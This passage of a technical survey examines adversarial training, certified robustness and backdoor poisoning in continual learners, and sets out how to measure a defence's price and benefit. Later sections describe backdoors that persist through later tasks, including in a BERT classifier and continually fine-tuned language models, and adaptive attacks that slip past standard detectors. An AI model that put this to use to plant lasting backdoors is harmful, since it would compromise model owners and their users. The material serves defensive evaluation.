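Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points when all the data is available and by 21 points with replay, where it also improves robustness less. The learner with 200 stored images scores below 20%, which is what a learner would score if it withstood every attack on the last task and none on the other four.

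### Why altered images speed up forgetting

With 200 stored images, adversarial training raised forgetting on clean images from 60 to 81 points. Mi and colleagues attribute this to how the loss treats old classes. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals the probability the model gives that class.

Suppose the learner learned to recognize bears in task 1 and is now learning wolves. It gives an unaltered wolf image a 5% probability of being a bear, so training pushes the bear score down with a strength of 0.05. An attack alters the image to raise that probability to 60%, and training on the altered image then pushes the bear score down twelve times as hard. After many such images, the model rarely predicts "bear", even for real bears.

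Replayed images of bears have the opposite effect, but there are few of them. Mi and colleagues found that altered images consistently produced larger gradients than clean images, especially early in training.

### Misleading attack directions

The second problem they identify is gradient obfuscation, which normally means that a model's gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, so attacks that follow the gradients fail while other attacks still succeed. In a replay learner, they attribute it to the model overfitting its few stored images, which makes the attacks generated for training point in the wrong directions.

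As evidence, they compare the directions of the learner's gradients with those of a network trained adversarially on all the data. The directions differ considerably, but less when the buffer is larger. This is only indirect evidence, because two networks trained on different data can have different gradients even if neither network's gradients are obscured.

A better test is whether an attack that uses no gradients does more damage. In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, Mi and colleagues try RayS, which only observes the model's answers. With 200 stored images, a learner trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, withstood RayS 7.6% of the time, while its accuracy under PGD was 15.7%. If the two figures are comparable, the gradients were indeed obscuring weaknesses. With 5,120 stored images, that sign disappears, since the figures were 17.9% for RayS and 16.3% for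 PGD.

### Adjusting the scores and choosing what to replay

Mi and colleagues address forgetting by adjusting the class scores, also called logits, and address obfuscation by choosing more carefully which images to store. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The learner draws images from the current task and from the buffer.
2. It attacks each image with PGD. For the current images, it counts the number of steps, $k$, at which the attack succeeds.
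3. It computes the class scores of the altered images and subtracts a correction $v_i$ from the score of each class $i$.
4. It computes the loss from the corrected scores and updates the weights.
5. It fills the buffer with a random selection of current images for which $k$ is below 5.

The correction for a class seen so far is

$$v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images of that class and $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable constant. Old classes have few images, so their correction is larger. With 500 stored images, the learner in the running example has 50 bears but 500 wolves, and the correction divides the odds of "bear" against "wolf" by ten. If an altered wolf had probabilities of 60% for bear, 30% for wolf and 10% for tractor, the corrected probability of a bear is 13%. The push against the bear score falls from 0.60 to 0.13. Mi and colleagues set $\alpha$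 to 3.5. Applied to the current classes, where it strengthens the protection of old ones, it would reduce the push to less than 0.01.

With a replayed bear, the correction instead makes "wolf" look more probable, so training pushes the wolf score down harder. Future classes get the average correction of the classes seen so far, because otherwise training would suppress their scores before the learner had seen any examples of them.

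Finding $k$ takes no extra computation, since the learner attacks the images anyway. An image that the learner misclassifies from the third attack step onward has $k=8$, so it stays out of the buffer. Such images lie close to the boundary between classes, and a learner with only a few stored images may fit that boundary too closely.

### What each part contributes

The next table starts with replay and TRADES on CIFAR-10, with 200 stored images, then adds the parts of the method. All figures are percentages, and the attacks use PGD.

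| Parts added | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, robust | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 15.7 | 78.8 | 51.3 |
| Image selection only | 18.2 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| Correction of old and current classes | 37.9 | 18.6 | 81.7 | 53.6 |
| The same correction, with image selection | 37.5 | 19.8 | 78.1 | 55.7 |
| Full method, with correction of future classes | 43.3 | 19.9 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

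When the model must choose among all classes, the correction accounts for nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy. Image selection adds only 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of about 1.8 between runs. When the task number is available, selection alone is as robust as the full method. Even the mildest selection, which excludes only images that the model misclassifies at all ten steps of the attack, reaches 59.9% robust accuracy.

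The full method's clean accuracy is 43.3%, which is 5.5 points below that of ordinary replay without adversarial training. The gap understates how much robustness reduces clean accuracy, because the correction would probably help ordinary replay too. DER++, a stronger replay learner, reached 65.6% with the same buffer and ordinary training.

Mi and colleagues emphasise that their method reduced forgetting on altered images by 34 points, from 65.0 to 30.8. However, robust accuracy rose by only four points, and forgetting fell partly because the model learned less in the first place. Final robust accuracy averaged 19.9% over five tasks, so the first four averaged at most 24.8%. Adding the 30.8 points forgotten puts their average best earlier accuracy at no more than 55.6%, compared with at least 65.0% without the method.

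The gains vary across other datasets. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, the method raised clean accuracy from 9.5% to 28.7% and robust accuracy from 5.4% to 12.8%. On Tiny ImageNet with 5,120 stored images, robust accuracy rose from 2.4% to 3.0%, which is of no practical use.

Two results in the supplement are reasons for caution. When the method is combined with basic adversarial training, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35.7% in one table and 47.7% in another, apparently for the same experiment. Also, an adaptive attack meant to exploit knowledge of the score correction was weaker than the ordinary attack. The learner scored 18.4% against the ordinary version of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 41.8% against the adaptive version. The adaptive test is therefore weak evidence of how the learner would perform against an attacker who understands the defence.

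### A backbone with a fixed and a changing half

Dynamic expansion gives each task its own expert, so learning a new task interferes less with old classes. In *Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build such a learner on a pretrained vision transformer. The learner trains on each image only once.

The transformer's last few layers exist in two copies, a static one that stays frozen during a task and a dynamic one that learns. A small network sets how much each copy's features contribute to the expert's input. After the task, the learner copies the dynamic weights into the static copy.

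Changing the dynamic copy could break the old experts, which learned from its earlier features. Ye and colleagues therefore penalise changes in an old expert's predictions, and in the statistical distribution of the features it produces, when the new features replace the old ones. The distribution penalty also covers altered images, and another term trains the current expert on such images.

The new expert also uses the old experts' features. Each old expert's weight depends on how much its predictions reveal about the new task's labels, a quantity called mutual information. If the new task is to tell wolves from tractors, an expert trained on bears and bicycles might label wolves as bears and tractors as bicycles. Its labels would all be wrong, but they would still be useful because they separate the two new classes.

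The results look much better than those of Mi and colleagues:

| Dataset | Best clean accuracy of a comparison method (%) | Framework, clean (%) | Framework, PGD (%) | Framework, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 79.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 44.8 | 66.5 |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 67.6 | 58.5 | 19.8 | 40.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.4 | 60.2 | 40.1 | 60.8 |

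The AutoAttack figures in the last column can't be valid measures of robustness. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they are higher than clean accuracy, which should be impossible because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. AutoAttack also includes improved versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does, but accuracy under AutoAttack is 11 to 22 points higher. Either the attacks were set up wrongly or the framework masks its gradients. The PGD column is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness, and a working AutoAttack might give far lower figures.

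The framework has no theoretical guarantee. Its clean accuracy is 9 points below the best comparison method on CUB200 and 6 points above the best on CIFAR-100, but the methods differ in too many ways for these gaps to show how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. Measuring that would require running the same framework without the adversarial terms.

### A certificate for each image

A proof avoids the problem of weak test attacks. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, train networks for which a simple calculation can show that no change within a given limit alters the prediction. The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with a range and works out the range of every later value in the network. If a layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, the midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ of the ranges become

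$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

A prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of its class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The wolf score has weights $(2,-1)$ and the tractor score has weights $(-1,1)$. The wolf score is 0.7 and can change by at most 0.3, so it stays between 0.4 and 1.0. The tractor score stays between −0.4 and 0. The lowest possible wolf score is 0.4 above the highest possible tractor score, so the model will answer "wolf" whatever the attacker does. In a deep network, the calculated ranges are often much wider than the true ones, so this method may fail to certify a prediction that is robust.

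To retain what it learned on old tasks, SHIELD uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. SHIELD stores a short list of numbers for each task, and the hypernetwork generates that task's classifier from it. Training on a new task penalizes changes to the classifiers generated for old ones. This requires neither old images nor a stored copy of each classifier.

Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss for the worst scores within the ranges. Krukowski and colleagues also blend pairs of training images and reduce the allowed change from $\epsilon$ to $|2\lambda-1|\,\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the first image. The limit is half its usual size for a three-to-one blend and zero for an even blend. This keeps the ranges from growing too wide between classes.

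### A gap in the theorem about old certificates

Krukowski and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 is meant to show when a certificate still holds after the model learns a new task. It requires that the update change the image's scores by no more than half the margin (0.2 in the example). As stated, this condition is not enough because it applies only to the unaltered image.

Suppose learning a new task changes the wolf weights from $(2,-1)$ to $(5,-6)$. The wolf score is still 0.7 and the tractor score hasn't changed, so the theorem's condition holds. But if the attacker changes both pixel values to 0.4, the wolf score drops to −0.4 and the tractor score is 0, so the model classifies the image as a tractor.

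The predictions would remain safe if the scores changed by less than half the margin for every permitted version of the image. A strong enough penalty on the classifier's weights achieves this, so the theorem's gap does not mean that SHIELD loses its certificates in practice. An owner can recalculate the certificate for any image at hand, but doing so for old training images requires keeping them, which the method is designed to avoid.

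### How much robustness SHIELD adds

In the task-incremental setting on CIFAR-100, SHIELD had 67.5% clean accuracy and 63.1% under AutoAttack. The best comparison method, which restricts weight updates to protect old tasks, had 67.2% and 36.6%. Robustness therefore does not seem to reduce clean accuracy.

The benefit is smaller on closer comparison. Without the worst-case loss, SHIELD still scored 56.6% under AutoAttack and 64.6% on clean images, so most of its lead over other methods must come from the hypernetwork, the blended images or other differences in training. On Tiny ImageNet, split into 40 tasks, an ordinary hypernetwork with no protection reached 46.4% under AutoAttack, against SHIELD's 51.8%. The attacks there could change each colour value by only 2 levels, a quarter of the limit used by Mi and colleagues.

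The usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy returns when the allowed perturbation grows. On shuffled digits, raising the limit in training from 0.01 to about 0.1 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 80.9% to 88.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 90.7%, although the network trained with the higher limit was also smaller.

Adding the same certified training to EWC gave a clean accuracy of 16.0% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 10%, so a designer who already uses EWC can't simply add robust training to it. SHIELD depends heavily on knowing the task number. When the number isn't given, SHIELD generates every task's classifier and uses the most confident one. On miniImageNet, a set of photographs split into ten tasks, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 57.9% with the task number to about 12% without it.

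The three methods' CIFAR-100 results are not directly comparable, since the networks, settings and attack sizes differ:

| Method | Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues, 2,000 stored images | Class-incremental | 28.7 | 12.8 | None |
| Mi and colleagues, 2,000 stored images | Task-incremental | 62.0 | 34.8 | None |
| Ye and colleagues, pretrained network | Class-incremental | 68.2 | At most 44.8 | None |
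| SHIELD | Task-incremental | 67.5 | 62.4 | Certificates for individual images |

None of these results supports relying on the model under attack when new classes arrive without task numbers. If task numbers are available, SHIELD is the most promising choice, provided an attacker could make only small changes to the inputs.

### When the attacks change and the classes do not

In continual adversarial defence, a related problem with a confusingly similar name, the model's classes stay the same but new kinds of attack appear over time, so each attack serves as a task. An owner might train a classifier of wolves and tractors to resist one attack, then retrain it against another and find that it no longer resists the first.

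*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) presents a framework for this problem on the grounds that no single defence can handle every threat. AIR, which Yuhang Zhou and Zhongyun Hua published in 2024, uses altered versions of the current images instead of storing old ones. According to Krukowski and colleagues, its tests covered sequences of only two or three attacks. Few-shot continual adversarial training, a topic at CVPR 2026, concerns the harder case where the defender has only a few examples of each new attack.

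These methods suit an owner whose classes are settled and whose attackers keep adapting, but they are a poor fit for a stream of new classes. Ye and colleagues used AIR as a comparison method on such a stream, where it reached only 49.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% under PGD. These low scores mainly reflect that AIR was designed for a fixed set of classes.

### Why a robust model can still learn a backdoor

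A learner that resists small changes at test time can still be vulnerable to poisoned training data. Adversarial training relies on correct labels. If an attacker puts a checkerboard on a photograph of a wolf and labels it as a tractor, the learner generates slightly altered copies of that image and learns to classify them all as tractors. The backdoor may then work even when the checkerboard is a little blurred or faded. SHIELD's certificate has the same limitation, since it can prove that a prediction is stable but not that the label it was learned from was correct.

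Most triggers also fall outside the permitted changes. A black-and-white checkerboard can change a colour value by up to 255 levels, far more than the 8 that Mi and colleagues allow. If a trigger is faint enough to fit within the limit, the learner also trains on clean wolf images with changes of that size and learns to keep classifying them as wolves, which might weaken the backdoor. None of the experiments on the three methods tests this.

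Mi and colleagues' choice of replay images could help an attacker. A model that has learned a backdoor is likely to be very confident about images with the trigger, so small changes to them would rarely alter its prediction. Those images would have a low $k$ and qualify for the buffer, while some clean but difficult photographs would not. An owner who expects both poisoned training data and perturbed test inputs should therefore filter incoming data before adversarial training and check the buffer for triggers.

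## Testing a defence and measuring its cost on clean tasks

A defence can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks, so before adopting one, the owner of a learner needs to measure how much harm it prevents and how much it lowers accuracy on clean tasks. This takes at least four training runs.

### Four runs of the same learner

The owner trains the learner with and without the defence, on a clean stream of tasks and on the same stream with poison added. Each symbol in the table is the final clean accuracy, averaged over all tasks.

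| | Clean stream | Attacked stream |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | $U_0$ | $U_1$ |
| With the defence | $D_0$ | $D_1$ |

Four differences between these numbers are useful:

- $U_0-U_1$ is the damage that the attack does to an unprotected learner. If an attack meant to cause general damage leaves it near zero, the attack was too weak to test anything.
- $D_1-U_1$ is the benefit of the defence under attack.
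- $D_0-D_1$ is the damage that gets past the defence. A small value proves little by itself, because a learner that ignores all new data also scores the same on both streams.
- $U_0-D_0$ is the price of the defence, meaning the accuracy lost on a clean stream.

The defended and undefended learners have to match in everything except the defence, including architecture, pretrained weights, memory size, task order and number of training steps. If the defence includes extra training, the undefended learner should get the same amount. Both also need equally careful tuning, since a badly tuned baseline makes the defence seem to reduce clean-task performance less than it does.

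Published studies most often omit one of the two clean runs, so readers can't calculate how much the defence changes clean accuracy. Hu and Duan report no defended clean run for their robust rule on images, and Ye and colleagues report no undefended one for their framework. Lin and colleagues report three of the four numbers for CIFAR-100. With the defence, their learner scored 93.2% on the clean stream and about 91% under the BadNets attack. Without it, the learner scored 89.9% under attack, but they did not train that version on clean data. If it would have scored 94% there, the defence lowers clean accuracy by about one point, but if it would have scored 91%, the defence raises clean accuracy, perhaps because of its five extra epochs of training.

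When testing against a backdoor, the owner should also add the trigger to test images in all four runs, including the clean ones. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, study prompt-based learners, which keep a pretrained network frozen and learn short sets of extra inputs, called prompts, to steer it. With one version of their trigger, learners trained only on clean data chose the attacker's class for 34% to 97% of images. A trigger like that works as an adversarial example, so filtering the training data can't stop it. The version they adopted had no effect on clean learners.

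### How many runs a small price requires

Results vary between runs, so a single run can mislead. In Lin and colleagues' main comparison, which uses one seed, the replay learner DER++ scored 33.0% on CIFAR-100 under BadNets. In their three-seed study, it averaged 42.9% with the same dataset and attack, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The gap is so large that the two experiments probably differed in more than the seed.

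If accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For the dynamic-expansion learners in the three-seed study, $s$ was roughly half a point. With three seeds, the standard error is 0.41 points, which is too large to distinguish a half-point drop in accuracy from no drop. Eight seeds would reduce it to 0.25. Using the same seeds, and therefore the same starting weights, with and without the defence usually reduces the noise further.

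Rare false alarms are easy to miss even with several seeds. The detector of Pawlak and colleagues apparently rejected one clean task in 45, and skipping a clean task lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by an estimated ten points. If the detector checks four tasks in each stream, false alarms would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points on average. Most streams would lose nothing, but about one in twelve would lose ten points or more. There is a 64% chance that five clean runs would contain no false alarms. The owner should therefore count rejections over many more clean tasks than are needed to compare accuracy.

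### When a defence pays for itself

Let $P=U_0-D_0$ be the price and $B=D_1-U_1$ the benefit. Suppose an attacker poisons a share $q$ of the tasks, and each attacked task does the same harm regardless of the others. The defence costs $P$ in the clean share and gains $B$ in the attacked share, so it pays if

$$qB>(1-q)P,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>q^*=\frac{P}{P+B}$$

A defence with no price pays whenever it has any benefit. One that has a price and no benefit under attack never pays.

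For risks, where lower is better, the subtractions are the other way round. In the heating example, the total risks without and with an attack were 0.70 and 3.20 under the standard rule, and 1.16 and 1.47 under the robust rule. The price is therefore 0.46 and the benefit 1.73, which gives the threshold of 21% found earlier:

$$q^*=\frac{0.46}{0.46+1.73}\approx0.21$$

This threshold barely changes over time. After ten months, when both rules have much lower risks, it is just under a quarter.

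In this example, the formula works with $q$ as the share of tasks poisoned because the learner fixes its steps in advance and each attack adds independent noise. In a neural network, one poisoned task may change how much harm the next one does. In that case, the owner can treat $q$ as the probability that an attacker poisons the whole stream in the way tested, which requires no assumption about individual tasks. Alternatively, the owner can poison several shares of the tasks, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and see where the defended learner starts to outperform the undefended one.

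For attacks at test time, $q$ is the share of test images that the attacker alters. With 200 stored images, the learner of Mi and colleagues scored 43.3% on clean images and 19.9% under attack, while ordinary replay scored 48.8% and 0.3%. These figures give a threshold of 22%. But an owner who didn't need robustness could use DER++, which scored 65.6% on clean images. If its accuracy under attack is also close to zero, the threshold rises to 53%. Comparing the same learner with and without the defence shows the defence's effect, but the decision to use it depends on the best undefended learner available.

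The threshold is also uncertain when the defence causes only a small drop in performance on clean tasks. If the benefit is five points and the drop is between 0.1 and 0.9 points, the threshold could be from 2% to 15%.

### Weighing a backdoor against ordinary errors

A backdoor hardly changes clean accuracy, so the formula would show almost no benefit from removing one. The owner has to decide how bad a successful trigger is. Suppose a share $r$ of the model's inputs carry the trigger, and each success costs as much as $c$ ordinary errors. If the defence lowers the attack success rate by $\Delta S$, it pays when

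$$r\,c\,\Delta S>P$$

where $\Delta S$ and $P$ are fractions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested feature shift tuning, a repair method that shows how high $P$ can be. It resets the final classifier and retrains the model on stored clean images from every task, while pushing the classifier away from its old weights. On a stream of ten tasks, the method reduced attack success from 99.6% to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 56.9% with 1,200 stored images, and to as low as 40.5% with 600. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 images preserved accuracy but left attack success at 97% or more.

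If a successful trigger does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the repair with 1,200 images does more good than harm when more than about one input in 1,800 carries the trigger. For the worst result with 600 images, the threshold is one in 450. Both calculations assume that the repair would lower an unattacked learner's accuracy by the same amount. Nguyen and colleagues still consider the method impractical, because it harms the model without checking whether there was an attack and requires data that a privacy-conscious owner may not keep.

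### Backdoors that survive later tasks

Some backdoors fade without any defence. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* planted three older kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. In one example, which used a replay learner and a photograph of a dog, all three had stopped working by the fourth task. An owner who measures attack success only at the end, and only with the defence, will credit the defence with forgetting that would have happened anyway. The owner should measure attack success after every task, with and without the defence.

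A defence also needs to be tested against backdoors designed to last. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked learners that classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The table compares their results with those of the two studies above. None of the learners had a defence.

| Study | Learners and tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* | Six image learners, five or ten tasks | 82–95% |
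| Nguyen and colleagues | Six prompt-based image learners, 20 tasks | 71–99% |
| Li and colleagues | Three graph learners, 20 to 35 tasks | 95–99.9% |

In the prompt-based experiments, only one learner had an attack success rate below 93% after 20 tasks. It combines all its prompts for every image, so the clean prompts still influence the answer when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy fell by about one point at most, too little for an owner to notice.

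The three studies assume attackers with very different levels of control. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker supplies correctly labelled images of a single class and never sees the model. The attackers in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* either alter the code that computes the loss or control the training of one task. Li and colleagues' attacker controls training on the first task and knows the learning method. An attacker who controls training could switch off a data filter, so an owner who fears this should test methods that inspect or repair the finished model. A filter is relevant when the attacker only supplies images.

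### Conditions to vary

A replay learner should be tested with poison already in its replay buffer. The owner can poison an early task, let the buffer fill, and compare the share of poison in the buffer with the share in the delivered data. If the share is higher in the buffer, the rule for choosing which images to store selects poisoned images at a higher rate than clean ones.

Defences should also be tested on tasks that recur. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the first task of a 20-task stream, then repeated that task at the 5th, 10th or 15th position. Attack success rose again each time, although they describe the repeats as benign. Institutions that repeatedly pass a model among themselves could strengthen a backdoor in the same way, without anyone adding new poisoned data.

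Many defences use validation images to set a threshold or a penalty. The owner should run such a defence once with trusted validation images and once with images the attacker supplied. If the defence works only in the first run, it depends on having data the attacker cannot tamper with.

The clean stream should include harmless tasks that look suspicious, such as photographs from a new camera, a class with twice as many images as the others, or a group of classes unlike any before. Accuracy lost because the defence rejects these tasks is part of its total accuracy loss on clean data. Hu and Duan's shuffled CIFAR-100 tasks include no such cases, so a test on them would probably underestimate that total.

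A test should also vary the amount of poison, from a handful of images to a whole task. Lin and colleagues used 5% except in one diagnostic plot, where they used 10%. The attack on prompt-based learners succeeded 99.6% of the time against one learner with only 25 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training data, and 92% of the time with five. All the poisoned images had correct labels, so a label check would find nothing, and five images are unlikely to form their own cluster.

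Finally, the owner should vary the order of the tasks and which one is attacked. Zhong and colleagues found that a backdoor planted early spread to more later tasks, but order makes little difference to persistent backdoors. Li and colleagues reversed and shuffled the 20 tasks of one dataset, and average attack success stayed between 93% and 98%. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the first, fourth or tenth of ten tasks and succeeded on more than 99% of images each time. These experiments had no defence, which may be more sensitive to order than the attack is, especially if it uses an early task as its clean reference.

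### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence that works only while the attacker is unaware of it offers little lasting protection. The owner should therefore give the simulated attacker the defence's code and settings, and let the attacker adapt the poison to them. The owner should test task-to-task verification with identical attacks on neighbouring tasks, the clustering filter with triggered images that have correct labels, and the decoy with a conspicuous trigger.

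*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* tests two defences on LwF, trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, against an attack that takes both defences into account. SentiNet looks for a small region of the image that determines the model's answer. I-BAU searches for small input changes that cause errors and retrains the model to resist them.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
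| None | 83% | 90% |
| SentiNet | 81% | 89.5% |
| I-BAU | 79% | 88% |

Both defences lowered accuracy at least as much as they lowered attack success. This evidence comes from only one learner on one dataset. Finding out how much the attacker's knowledge mattered would also require testing the same defences against the original attack.

The attack on prompt-based learners was not adapted to particular defences, but when Nguyen and colleagues applied two standard tests at several points in a ten-task stream, neither distinguished the attacked learner from a clean one. The first test, Neural Cleanse, looks for an unusually small pattern that sends every image to one class. The second, STRIP, blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

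Li and colleagues tried five defences on a graph learner with 35 tasks. One was the decoy method of Umer and Polikar, and the other four came from research on graphs. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

| Defence | Accuracy lost, task number given (points) | Attack success, task number given | Accuracy lost, no task number (points) | Attack success, no task number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
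| AGNNCert | 0.2 | 99% | 0.1 | 98% |
| Decoy | 2.6 | 97% | 3.3 | 96% |
| OD | 0.7 | 97% | 1.4 | 96% |
| RIGBD | 1.6 | 95% | 2.7 | 94% |
| A²GBD | 8.2 | 92% | 9.1 | 89% |

In Li and colleagues' tests on attacked streams, the strongest defence lowered accuracy by eight or nine points and still let about nine in ten attacks succeed. The attack itself lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the defence would probably also lower accuracy by about eight or nine points on clean data, but they report no run of the defence on clean data to confirm this.

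The decoy performed poorly against triggers made of extra nodes and links in a graph, but this doesn't show how well it works against faint patterns in photographs.

Small choices by the attacker can strongly affect how well a defence works. Li and colleagues limited how conspicuous their trigger's structure could be. In the setting without task numbers, their attack succeeded against RIGBD 94% of the time with this limit and 70% without it. Testing only the more conspicuous trigger would have made the defence look far more effective than it was against the subtler one.

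A badly designed adaptive attack can be weaker than the ordinary one, as Mi and colleagues' was, so the owner should run both and judge the defence by the worse result.

### From small images to language models

Researchers have tested most of these defences on small images, such as CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. *BadGCL* tests five defences on graphs, but with only one learner and one dataset.

Persistent backdoors also work on text. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* attacked a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model. The classifier learned ten tasks, each of which was to sort online posts into two topics, and the attacker planted the backdoor in the first. Attack success averaged 93% over the ten tasks and was lowest in the last, at 85%, while accuracy fell by about 0.9 points per task. The learner was XdG, which needs to be given the task number. Choosing between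 two topics is simpler than writing text, so these figures may not carry over to models that generate text.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Jing Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors meant to survive when an owner keeps fine-tuning a language model. Li and colleagues adapted the attack from that paper, P-Trojan, to graphs, where it succeeded 85% to 91% of the time with task numbers and 58% to 68% without them. Those figures are for graph learners and don't measure how well a defence would protect a language model.

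The owner of a continually fine-tuned language model would have to do the four runs on that model. With five seeds and three attacks, that is ten clean runs and 30 attacked ones, which take a lot of compute if the model is large. Saving the model after every task reduces the compute needed, because a clean run and an attacked run with the same seed and defence are identical until the first poisoned task. If the attack begins on the eighth of ten tasks, the attacked run can start from the clean model saved after the seventh and train on only the last three.
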